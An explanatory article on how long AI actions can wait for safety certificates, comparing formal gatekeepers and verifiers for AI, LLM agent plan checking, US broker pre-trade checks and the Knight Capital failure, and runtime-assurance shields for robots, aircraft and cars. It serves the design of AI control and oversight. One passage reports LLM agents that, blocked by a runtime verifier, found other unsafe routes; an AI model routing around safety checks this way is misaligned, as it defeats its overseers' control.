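# How long AI actions can wait for safety certification: a comparison of domains

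## What a gatekeeper certifies and how much time it has

In AI safety research, a gatekeeper is a trusted component that lets an AI system, or one of its actions, through only after a checker has accepted a certificate of safety. A certificate is evidence, attached to an output, that a small and simple program can check to confirm that a stated property holds, such as that a controller will keep the water in a reservoir below the top of the dam, or that a program never reads outside its own memory. The idea comes from formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program or a machine meets its specification. In most safety testing of AI models, by contrast, evaluators ask a model a sample of questions and look for bad answers, so they learn little from a clean result about the questions they did not ask.

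Whether a gatekeeper is practical depends on how long a certificate takes to produce and check, and on the action's latency tolerance, which is the longest delay before the action loses its purpose, becomes unsafe, or the losses from waiting exceed the benefit of certification. Both can vary a great deal within a single industry. On a power grid, protection equipment acts in milliseconds, while operators typically recompute dispatch (how much each power station should produce) about every five minutes. It therefore makes more sense to ask about a decision layer, meaning a group of decisions that people or machines make at the same rhythm, than about electricity as a whole.

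### The parts of a gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how actions change the part of the world that matters for safety. For a controller that opens and closes the gates of a reservoir, it would relate rainfall, inflow and gate positions to the water level. In the formal version, the model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a probability distribution over what happens next, or a set of distributions where the designers are unsure which one is right. The model must cover every effect that bears on the specification, but it can leave out others. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to err on the pessimistic side where that is feasible, which will lead the verifier to reject some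 actions that would have done no harm.

The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, often with a bound on the probability of harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives an example: the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. Without the comparison with doing nothing, floods that no gate setting could have prevented would count against the reservoir controller.

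The verifier proves or estimates how well the AI system meets the specification, according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. The difference between levels 6 and 8 matters when time is short. A level 6 verifier samples possible cases and would cover all of them if it ran forever, but if an engineer stops it at a deadline, nobody knows how much it has missed. A level 8 verifier comes with a formula for how much remains uncovered, so its result is still usable if the engineer stops it after a fixed time.

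A guarantee can be no better than the world model behind it. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, as Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote. With ε at 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is 99.0% over 10 steps and 90.5% over 100. A shorter horizon gives a stronger guarantee but requires more frequent certification.

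### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding a certificate usually takes far longer than checking it. For example, someone trying to show that 1,022,117 is not prime might divide it by each prime in turn, and would fail 168 times before reaching 1,009, which divides it exactly. Someone given the factors 1,009 and 1,013 as a certificate needs only one multiplication to check them. Finding the factors is proof search, and multiplying them is proof checking. The person checking doesn't need to trust, or even know, whoever found the factors.

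The example also shows how much search times vary. If the number had been even, the first division would have found a factor, whereas the multiplication takes about the same effort for any pair of that size. If the search stops after 100 failed divisions, the number may or may not be prime. Similarly, an action that has no certificate at the deadline may be safe, but with a proof that nobody has found yet.

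Dalrymple builds on this gap between finding and checking. He wants to let powerful AI systems do the search without anyone having to understand how they work, and to trust only the checker, which should be simple enough for people to verify by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a checker would take a few hundred lines of code. ARIA published Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026, after redirecting the programme to focus first on cybersecurity. The thesis applies the same reasoning to systems that contain neural networks. The standard example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy in a pendulum with friction. If it keeps falling as the system moves, the system must settle down. Writing one by hand for a complicated controller may be hopeless, but an AI system can train a candidate, and a small checker can then test whether the candidate has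 the required property.

Some certificates take more work to check than a multiplication. In a revised text of the first *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Dalrymple (2024) also allows certificates that are records of a randomised calculation. The checker must confirm that the random numbers match a public source and that the record is valid, which presumably takes more work the longer the record is.

### Controllers, plans and single actions

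How much any of this delays an action depends on what the certificate is about.

Engineers can certify a whole controller once, before deployment. The proof then has to cover every situation that the world model allows, but individual actions don't have to wait for a proof. This is the main workflow in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis. Reinforcement learning first shapes an AI system into a form that is easy to verify. A proof search then produces a certificate that, for every plausible starting condition, the probability of unsafe behaviour stays at or below a set percentage. A verified checker accepts the certificate, and the last step reads "then deploy the proven system". In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues also formally define the guarantee as applying to a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on everything observed so far.

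A gatekeeper can also certify a plan, or a set of permitted actions, for a limited period. Dalrymple and colleagues describe deploying a system over a finite horizon, after which it must pass verification again, shut down or switch to a safe mode. They expect verification to be less complex for shorter horizons. For the reservoir, a certificate issued each morning might show that any gate opening between 20% and 40% is safe until the next morning, given the forecast. The controller can then move the gate as often as needed, and the only check before each move is whether the new opening is within that range.

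The gatekeeper can instead certify each action on its own. The 2024 thesis calls this variant runtime verification and gives the example of the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an untrusted controller with a backup. The proof then only has to cover the system's current state. In the revised text, Dalrymple considers runtime verification particularly useful where proving all possible cases in advance would take exponential computation. But all the certification work for each action must now be done before that action's deadline. The deadline need not be tight. One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a system that verifies whether the risk of harmful use of a given DNA sequence stays below a bound, and a laboratory can usually wait for that answer before it makes the DNA.

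Certifying every action is only one reading of what a gatekeeper does. It comes from Dalrymple and colleagues' statement that "any output must be approved by the verifier", and only a footnote adds that their approach also includes verification before deployment. The objection that gatekeepers are too slow for real-time control applies mainly to checks on each action. For a controller certified before deployment, the doubt is whether anyone can find a proof broad enough to cover everything the controller may encounter.

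### When to check an AI agent's plan

Agents built on large language models (LLMs) work through a task by choosing one action after another, often calls to software tools, and frequently make up the plan as they go. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, sort the research on such agents by the moment of verification:

- Before execution, the checker sees the complete plan and can reject it before anything irreversible happens. This only works if a complete plan exists, and most of the methods in this group need a finite workflow that someone has laid out in advance.
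- Before each step, the checker looks at the next action, or at most a few actions ahead. It can cope with an improvised plan, but it cannot verify actions that the agent has not yet generated.
- Afterwards, the checker goes through the record of the finished task. This helps with audits and with later improvements. It has no deadline to meet, and for the same reason it cannot serve as a gate.

Of the 38 studies in the survey, 15 verify before execution, 8 at runtime and 6 afterwards. The other 9 are mostly background works to which the question of timing does not apply. These counts are rough because the first search missed ten eligible studies, which the team found when it repeated the search in September 2026.

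Certifying each step of a task does not ensure that the whole task is safe. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues give much weight to one study of agents that handle transactions for customers, though they call for an independent replication. A runtime verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but because the agents found other unsafe routes, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. If the result holds more widely, such agents would need a certificate for the plan, and a faster check on each step would not help them much.

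### The time budget

For an action that waits on its own certificate, four things have to happen before the deadline:

proposing + proof search + proof checking + transmission ≤ deadline

Proposing is the time the AI system needs to work out the action, and transmission is the time measurements, actions and certificates take to travel between machines. The clock starts when the situation that calls for the action arises, before the gatekeeper receives a request, so a slow AI model leaves less time for the proof.

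Engineers can reduce each term separately. Ammann wants a checker that runs in parallel and sits close to the AI model, possibly on the same hardware. He also wants each agent to work on a local copy of the shared data so that none waits for a network round trip. These are aims for checking and transmission, not measurements. Advance certification, in which engineers certify a controller, a plan or a set of permitted actions beforehand, removes proof search from the sum entirely and leaves a quick test of whether the action falls within what the certificate covers.

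The sum also leaves out work on the world model and the specification, because people do it beforehand. This work is hard to get right, and a gatekeeper with the wrong specification approves the wrong things, however fast it checks. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

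Average time is a poor guide to whether the budget holds. Suppose that proposing, checking and transmission together take one second, and that proof search takes one second in 99 cases out of 100 and 60 seconds in the other. The average total is about 2.6 seconds, well under a five-second deadline, but one action in a hundred takes 61 seconds and misses it. A system that acts every five seconds acts 17,280 times a day, so it would miss about 173 deadlines daily.

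The consequences of those 173 cases depend on the fallback, which is what the system does when no certificate arrives in time. It may stop, hold its last setting or hand over to a backup controller. Stopping is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use, and they ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system into a safe state. For the car, they suggest that the backup satisfy a smaller core specification, even outside the scenarios that the main world model describes. In the revised ARIA thesis, Dalrymple likewise wants a backup policy that performs the task less well but satisfies the safety specification in a wider range of situations.

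In the simplex design, the system takes an action only after verifying that the backup could very likely still recover afterwards. If the next certificate fails or comes too late, the backup takes over from a position that the previous check already covered. If the backup first had to find its own proof, that proof could also fail or come too late.

If there is a safe fallback, the 173 misses reduce performance somewhat, and engineers can reasonably design for the typical case. Without one, every miss is a hazard, and the time budget has to cover the slowest case the search can produce, which may be hard to bound. Some fallbacks are safe only for a while. A reservoir gate can hold its position for five seconds without harm, but holding it through a night of heavy rain becomes dangerous, so a long run of missed deadlines needs a different plan from a single miss.

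### Physical deadlines and economic ones

Some deadlines are physical, and the operator cannot extend them. If flood water will reach a dam at a certain hour, opening a gate after that is no use. Physical deadlines also depend on the state of the system, so a fuller reservoir leaves less time to act. A gatekeeper that is fast enough on most days may therefore be too slow on the day when the action matters most.

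Other deadlines are economic. The action would still work later, but waiting costs money. A hydropower company that holds back water while it waits for a certificate loses revenue from the electricity it could have sold. The wait has no physical limit, so the operator has to compare the cost of the delay with what the certificate saves.

An invented example shows the comparison. An action carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £10 million loss, and certification would cut that chance to 1 in 100,000. The expected loss falls from £10,000 to £100, so the certificate saves £9,900 in expectation. If delay costs £500 an hour, the action can wait 19.8 hours before waiting costs more than certification saves. If delay costs £500 a second, it can wait 19.8 seconds. In general:

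longest worthwhile wait = (reduction in probability × size of loss) ÷ cost of delay per unit of time

The table varies the two probabilities and keeps the £10 million loss.

| Chance of loss without certificate | Chance of loss with certificate | Expected saving | Wait at £500 an hour | Wait at £500 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | £9,900 | 19.8 hours | 19.8 seconds |
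| 1 in 1,000 | zero | £10,000 | 20 hours | 20 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | £5,000 | 10 hours | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | £900 | 1.8 hours | 1.8 seconds |

At the hourly rate, a perfect certificate would justify waiting only 12 minutes longer than the certificate in the first row. If errors in the world model leave a 1 in 2,000 chance of loss however good the proof is, the worthwhile wait halves. The starting risk affects the wait most. An action that was already fairly safe is worth delaying for less than two hours, and for a new AI system the starting risk is probably the number the operator knows least about.

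The calculation treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £10 million as equal to a certain loss of £10,000. A firm that the loss would bankrupt has reason to wait longer. So does anyone whose action endangers other people, unless the £10 million already includes those people's losses. The cost of delay may not be steady, since an hour's wait may cost almost nothing until a contract lapses. The calculation also leaves out the price of the certificate.

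### One certificate for many actions

The cost of the proof search can decide whether certification is worthwhile. Suppose the search takes £20,000 worth of computing and expert time. That is too much for the single action above, where certification saves £9,900. If the same certificate covers 1,000 such actions, the search costs £20 per action.

Search time can be spread over many actions in the same way. A controller that acts every five seconds cannot wait for a ten-hour proof search before each action. But if one certificate covers the controller for 30 days, it covers 518,400 actions, so the search averages about 0.07 seconds per action and finishes before the first action is due. If the certificate lasts only one day, the average rises to about two seconds per action, and the search for the next certificate takes ten hours of every 24, which is still workable. If conditions change so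 quickly that a certificate lasts only eight hours, a search that starts when the last one finished will end two hours after the old certificate expires, and the controller will have to rely on the fallback for those two hours.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect developers to save work from one AI system to the next. Developers would have to repeat a thorough set of empirical tests for each new system, but good specifications and scalable verification methods, once they exist, would probably serve for the next system with much less extra work. This is a forecast, since such methods do not yet exist for the most capable models.

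A broad certificate is harder to find than a narrow one, and it rests on assumptions about every action it covers. A runtime monitor is therefore needed to watch the running system and trigger the fallback when those assumptions stop holding. Dalrymple proposes that it track the sensor readings and state estimates on which the proof depends. At the reservoir, it might compare the measured inflow with the range in the world model. The monitor has its own deadline, because it must detect the departure while there is still enough time, and enough room behind the dam, for the fallback to work.

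## Share orders: compulsory checks in microseconds

Computers that trade shares can react to a price change in microseconds, which leaves very little time for a safety check. Even so, since 2011 US law has required brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The checks are much simpler than proofs, but they block any order that fails.

### The Market Access Rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires risk controls at brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar private trading venue. The controls must cover both customers' orders and trades the firms make with their own money. The rule ended "naked" access, in which some brokers let customers send orders under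 the broker's identifier with no checks. One industry estimate had put such access at 38% of daily US share trading.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks, although it may assign some of the regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the customer better. It can buy the software from someone else, but not from the customer or the customer's affiliates. The SEC objected that customers who supplied the software would in effect be policing themselves. A gatekeeper for an AI system needs the same separation, because otherwise the system could raise its own limits.

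The automated checks must be reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or the firm past a preset limit on its own capital
- orders with an implausible price or size, such as 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who meant 2,000 shares at $2
- orders that look like duplicates
- orders that break a rule the broker can only comply with beforehand, such as a trading halt or a ban on a customer trading a particular share.

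The SEC used an example to show why the checks must come before orders are sent. If a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. For the same reason, brokers must count orders towards the credit limit when they are sent, rather than waiting to see which ones result in trades.

### Comparing an order with preset limits

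These checks are fast because each takes only a multiplication, an addition and a comparison, with no proof search. Suppose a customer has used $980,000 of a $1 million credit limit and orders 300 shares at $20. The order adds $6,000, bringing the total to $986,000, so it passes. A fourth such order would bring the total to $1,004,000, and the broker's system would reject it. The system does not need to forecast the share price or understand the algorithm placing the order.

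Setting the limits is the slow part. The SEC expects brokers to look into a customer's business, finances and trading patterns before choosing a credit limit, and to keep the limit under review. This resembles advance certification, but it relies on human judgement rather than a proof.

If the broker has counted correctly, a credit check of this kind stops any order that would take the customer over the limit, however badly the algorithm behaves. It does not test whether the trade is sensible, and it does not cap the loss. A customer who sells $1 million of borrowed shares will lose more than $1 million if the price more than doubles.

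The check for duplicates is less reliable, because two identical orders may come from a fault or from a customer who wants twice as many shares. Some firms warned the SEC that the check would lead brokers to reject genuine orders. The SEC kept the requirement but let brokers take each customer's trading history into account.

The rule does allow one prediction, which is how likely open orders are to execute. The SEC lets brokers use a model of this to discount those orders, as long as they monitor its accuracy. Traders using some strategies send many orders that result in few trades, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the exposure. A broker that counts $10 million of open orders at 10% uses up $1 million of the limit. The discount adds only one multiplication to the check, but if half of those orders execute in a sudden fall, the real exposure is $5 million.

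### The delay that checks add

*Land of Sponsored Access*, a trade-press article published by Global Trading when naked access was still legal, gives typical delays for three routes to the market. Unchecked orders took 250 to 350 microseconds. Checked orders from computers housed next to the exchange's own took 550 to 750 microseconds, and orders through a broker's ordinary systems took 4 to 8 milliseconds. On these figures, the checks, presumably done in software, added 200 to 500 microseconds, though the routes may have differed in other ways too.

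Some brokers now run the checks on specialised chips. In announcements listed by A-Team Insight, another trade publication, Deutsche Bank claimed 1.35 microseconds for its checks, and the technology firm Fixnetix claimed 740 nanoseconds for a gateway with more than 20 checks. These are the sellers' own figures, so at best they indicate the order of magnitude.

Some brokers are slower. In Markets Media's *Assessing Latency and Trading Speed*, Johan Sandblom of the broker Lime Trading claims that some competitors take hundreds of milliseconds and others seconds. He also says that an order can take hundreds of microseconds to travel from another exchange's data centre to the New York Stock Exchange's. If the claims for the chips are roughly right, the check takes much less time than that journey.

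How much a delay matters depends on the trader. Someone buying shares for a pension can wait several seconds, although the Chicago Fed points out that anyone who places an order risks the price moving in the meantime. When the price of a share-index future moves in Chicago, other traders race to trade against quotes elsewhere that are now out of date, and the second to arrive may get nothing.

Traders race to get their orders in first, but if every broker's check took the same 300 microseconds, the checks wouldn't change the sequence in which orders arrive. A compulsory check is therefore easier for brokers to accept than a voluntary one, which would put careful brokers at a disadvantage. Still, one firm told the SEC that the delay would make some small trading firms' algorithms useless. The SEC accepted that the rule would probably slow orders, reduce liquidity and raise trading costs, but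 judged that the benefits justified these effects.

Brokers still compete on how fast they check orders. In October 2012 the Chicago Fed warned that some might adopt less stringent checks to get orders out sooner. A regulator therefore has to look at what each broker checks as well as whether it checks.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. About a year after the rule took effect, it lost more than $460 million on orders sent by mistake. These details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

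Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers.

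On 1 August the flag started Power Peg on that server, and Power Peg kept sending child orders because the count that used to stop it was gone. From 212 parent orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long in some stocks and about $3.15 billion short in others.

Knight's checks came before SMARS, but the parent orders were fine and the fault was inside SMARS. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders went to the market, such as comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Knight limited prices to within 9.5% of the best quoted price, but the limit did not apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

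Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block orders. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would probably have stopped the orders within seconds. Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

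A check on each child order had to finish within a fraction of a millisecond, but Knight had five days between first installing the code and starting the programme, enough time for a second technician to compare the eight servers. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for such a double-check could have prevented the episode. On the morning the programme started, from about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30.

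How to respond was a third decision, and Knight's staff had minutes to make it. They looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because Power Peg then started on those servers too. The obvious fallback was to disconnect SMARS, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

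### When rejecting an order is dangerous

For most orders, rejection is a tolerable fallback. The customer may miss a good price, but their holdings stay the same and they can correct and resend the order.

This doesn't work for an order that would reduce a risk the customer already has. Suppose a trading firm has just bought $5 million of shares and wants to protect itself from a general fall by selling short $5 million of a fund that tracks the market. The broker's system rejects the second order because it is unusually large. If the market and the shares both fall 2% before the problem is fixed, the firm loses about $100,000 that the hedge would have covered. Such rejections are probably more common in a turbulent market, when prices are far from their usual range and waiting is most expensive.

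A firm in Knight's situation has a similar problem once the faulty orders stop, because a limit that blocks every new order also blocks the trades the firm needs to get out of its unwanted positions. In the simplest case, the broker can let customers sell shares they already own, which requires only one more number, the current holding. Recognising a hedge in a different share or fund is harder, because the broker must estimate how the two prices move together. That estimate is a small world model, and it may fail in a crisis. The broker could prepare it in advance and give the customer a separate allowance for hedges, but the allowance would then let through some orders that turn out not to be hedges.

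### What a microsecond check leaves out

Share trading suggests that even very fast actions can be checked first, but that speed limits how much the check can cover. The SEC requires brokers to test for trading halts and credit limits before an order goes out, but lets them look for fraud and manipulation afterwards, as long as they do so in a timely way. A manipulator who trades just before the market closes to push up the closing price, for example, may send orders that each look normal.

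But speed is only part of the reason. Manipulation often depends on intent, which isn't recorded in the order. A broker that gives another broker access to the market may also see only the combined trades of that broker's customers. Holding each order for a day would not reveal the intent or the individual customers' trades.

Speed matters more where several checkers share a limit. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a $1 million credit limit who trades on five exchanges. The broker may set a limit of $200,000 at each, but it cannot transfer the unused part from one exchange to another. Each check is faster because it needs no messages from the other four exchanges, and the customer still cannot exceed $1 million in total. However, a customer who trades on only one exchange has to stop at $200,000, so the check rejects some orders that a slower one would have allowed.

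As with advance certification, a broker could do slow calculations beforehand, for example by running a risk model overnight to set the next day's limits. But with a deadline of microseconds, the broker can't run a long calculation about a particular order using information that has just arrived.

### AI trading agents

The Market Access Rule applies to the broker's connection to the market, so its limits should apply equally to orders from a person, a conventional algorithm or an AI model. Regulators have started to consider what other controls AI agents may need. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, included separate sections on the Market Access Rule and, for the first time, generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA considers ongoing human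 monitoring of model outputs essential. It also suggests that firms may need new ways to oversee autonomous agents, including tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems.

Nobody can read 1,000 orders a second, so people monitoring fast trading can only watch totals and be ready to disconnect. Knight's staff were watching totals, and the orders continued for 45 minutes. Automatic limits would still have to handle individual orders.

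An agent built on a large language model will often be much slower than a conventional trading algorithm. If it takes two seconds to decide on an order, a check of 350 microseconds adds less than 0.02% to that time. A broker could run a much longer check on such an agent's orders with little relative delay, perhaps simulating how each order would change the risk of the customer's whole portfolio.

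## Robots, aircraft and cars: checking commands while the machine moves

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If there is an obstacle 35 m ahead, the car must start braking within 10 m, a distance it covers in half a second. In that time, it has to sense the obstacle, plan a response and check the plan.

Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, give the general formula:

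time available = distance to obstacle ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The time available for a check shrinks quickly as speed rises. At 15 m/s the same car has 1.4 seconds, and at 22 m/s about 0.2 seconds. At 25 m/s it needs 39 m to stop, so no check would be fast enough. A car's deadline depends largely on its own speed, unlike a share trader's, which depends on how fast other traders are. A gatekeeper that needs more time can therefore slow the car down.

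Sensing takes up part of the half-second. In simulations by Sharma and colleagues, an object-detection model on an onboard computer took 95 milliseconds (ms) per image. A larger model on a remote server took 29 ms, plus a median of 22 ms for the network. Either way, about 400 ms or more would remain. But the camera took only ten images a second, and the car braked only after detecting an obstacle consistently in several of them, so each extra image added another 100 ms.

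The larger model also detected obstacles almost 20 m earlier, which adds about a second at 20 m/s. Better sensing may therefore gain more time for a check than a faster checker would. However, the remote server depends on a network that is sometimes slow. When Sharma and colleagues raised the network delay to 55–65 ms, a truck at high speed braked too late.

### Acting on late information

The half-second is similar to the controllability value of a state, which *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) defines as the largest delay in incoming information under which the state stays safe. The value is a number of time steps, up to a chosen maximum. A state with a value of zero is safe only if the information arrives without delay.

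Cano Córdoba and colleagues account for delays when designing shields, which are programs that replace unsafe actions with safe ones. In one example, two cars approach an intersection, and the shield controls only one. The model records each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 m and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.15 million combinations. A computer works out beforehand which actions keep the shielded car safe in each combination, whatever the other car does. If information arrives late, the shield must also store the car's actions since the last observation. It then allows only actions that are safe from every position the two cars could have reached.

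Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of 0.5 seconds, 48 seconds for a delay of 1 second and 167 seconds for a delay of 1.5 seconds. This is a form of advance certification, so the cars do not have to wait for it. In theory, the computation can grow exponentially with the delay. The team limits this growth by first discarding states already unsafe under a shorter delay.

In a driving simulator, the shielded car avoided a collision in every intersection scenario the team tried, but it braked earlier when its information was late. With longer delays, the shield also switched on and off several times during one approach, because it acted on the worst case and the other car usually did something less dangerous. In a second example, the team assumed that a pedestrian can move 1 m in half a second, so after a delay of 1.5 seconds the pedestrian may be 3 m closer than the car's data shows.

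In the pedestrian tests, the car sometimes reached a state in which the shield permitted no action, because the model rounds positions and speeds. The car never broke the safety specification, but in those states the shield could not guarantee that it wouldn't. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, later added shields that use probabilities instead of worst cases, with automated valet parking as the example.

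### The black-box simplex architecture

A shield of this kind must have a response worked out in advance for every state, which is infeasible for a group of fifteen aircraft. The black-box simplex architecture, Dalrymple's example of runtime verification, checks only what could happen from the machine's current state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) adapts an older design in which engineers had to prove beforehand that the backup controller was safe. In the new version, neither the main controller nor the backup needs a proof, and only the decision module, which checks and stores commands, has to be correct.

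At each time step:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller produces a candidate sequence, which starts with that command and continues with commands meant to bring the machine to safety.
3. The decision module checks the candidate. If the candidate is permanently safe, it replaces the sequence already in store. If not, the module keeps the old sequence.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored sequence to the machine and removes it from the sequence. If only one command is left, the module keeps repeating it.

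A sequence of commands is permanently safe if, under every disturbance in the model, the machine stays within its safety limits while following the sequence and while repeating the last command forever. A car's sequence could end with the car stopped at the roadside, and a drone's could end with the drone at an emergency landing site. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, but they can fly in circles that do not cross.

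If the check runs out of time, the module abandons it and sends the next command from the stored sequence. Engineers can set a similar time limit for a controller that freezes and returns nothing. The main controller takes over again as soon as a later check succeeds.

Suppose the car in the braking example chooses a command every 0.1 seconds, and its main controller always proposes driving on. At 35 m from the obstacle, the candidate is "drive on for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop". This takes 27 m, so the module accepts it. The car moves 2 m, and "brake to a stop" remains stored as the fallback. If the next check is late, the car brakes for 0.1 seconds, loses 0.8 m/s and may then be able to drive on. If no check is late, the module accepts the first four candidates and rejects the fifth, at 27 m, because the car would stop exactly at the obstacle. The car then brakes and stops 2 m short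 of it.

The formal description treats all four steps as instantaneous. On a real machine they take time, so the module would have to start from a prediction of where the machine will be when the check ends.

### Why a late check is still safe

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as the decision module accepts only permanently safe command sequences and has one stored at the start.

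The proof is by induction on the time step. At the start, the stored sequence is permanently safe by assumption. Suppose it is permanently safe at some step. The module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe sequence. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the new state, because the definition covers every disturbance. The stored sequence is therefore permanently safe at the next step, and so at every step while the machine runs.

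The proof does not depend on how fast the check is, because a late check has the same effect as a rejection. A slow checker makes the machine less useful but not less safe. Even a module that rejected everything would satisfy the theorem, but a robot that started at rest would never move.

Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The main controller's command reaches the machine at every step if:

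- each command it proposes leads to a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists
- the backup controller always finds a permanently safe sequence beginning with the proposed command, if there is one
- the decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence and rejects all others.

These conditions are hard to meet. The second requires a backup controller that always finds a way out if one exists, and the third fails whenever the module runs out of time while checking a safe sequence. An AI system under this architecture is therefore likely to be interrupted sometimes even when its commands are safe.

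The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this overly burdensome, since conventional control theory needs one too. Their argument is reasonable for a robot's motors but less convincing for a car, because the model must then include other drivers.

### Seven robots and fifteen F-16s

In the first simulation, seven robots started on a circle and each tried to reach the opposite side. The model had 28 variables, four for each robot, and the robots received new commands every 0.3 seconds. At the eleventh step, the backup controller produced a sequence in which two robots' paths crossed. The decision module rejected it and used the stored sequence, and the robots avoided a collision. In a harder test with twelve robots, the module rejected ten proposals. All twelve robots reached their targets and stayed at least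 1.724 units apart, where the required minimum was 1.7.

Because the sensors can be wrong, the module has to check a range of possible positions and speeds. It uses a reachability computation, which encloses every state the robots could reach at each step. On a laptop this took about 1.5 ms with uncertain sensors, and about 2 ms with small random pushes at every step. Both are under 1% of the time between commands. These figures exclude the controllers' planning time, which may be much longer. The robots' equations of motion are also linear, which makes the computation easy.

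The second simulation used F-16 fighter aircraft, each modelled by nonlinear equations with 16 variables, or 240 variables for a group of fifteen. Each aircraft flew at 807 feet per second towards the far side of a circle and received a new command every two seconds. Two aircraft flying head-on at this speed get 3,228 feet closer between commands, more than twice the separation limit of 1,500 feet, so checking only the next command would be useless.

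The backup controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. On their own, the networks let two aircraft in a group of three pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet in the same scenario and 1,500.5 feet in the test with fifteen aircraft. The second result was only six inches above the 1,500-foot limit, which suggests that the module interfered about as little as it could, but also leaves almost no room for error in the model. The limit was cautious, since a near mid-air collision is usually defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other.

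The module checked the F-16s by simulating one predicted course for each aircraft, without disturbances. Unlike the robot result, which covers small pushes, the F-16 result therefore does not cover wind or sensor errors. Mehmood and colleagues doubt that Flow*, an existing reachability tool, would scale to 240 variables.

It is also less certain here that the checks would finish in time. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If a computer simulates the fifteen aircraft one after another, checking a 60-second backup sequence takes about 16 seconds, eight times the interval between commands. With a separate processor for each aircraft, it takes about 1.1 seconds. Late checks would not endanger the aircraft, but would keep them on their stored backup sequences for much of the flight.

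### Cars among other road users

A car's gatekeeper has to allow for people whose movements nobody can predict exactly. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) handled this by verifying a limited property called legal safety. A legally safe car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules, but a driver who runs a red light may still hit it.

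*Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) describes such a check. A conventional planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The verifier then calculates every position those road users could legally reach and finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car could still avoid a collision. From that point it plans an emergency trajectory that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place. The car may carry out only the safe part of the original plan followed by the emergency trajectory.

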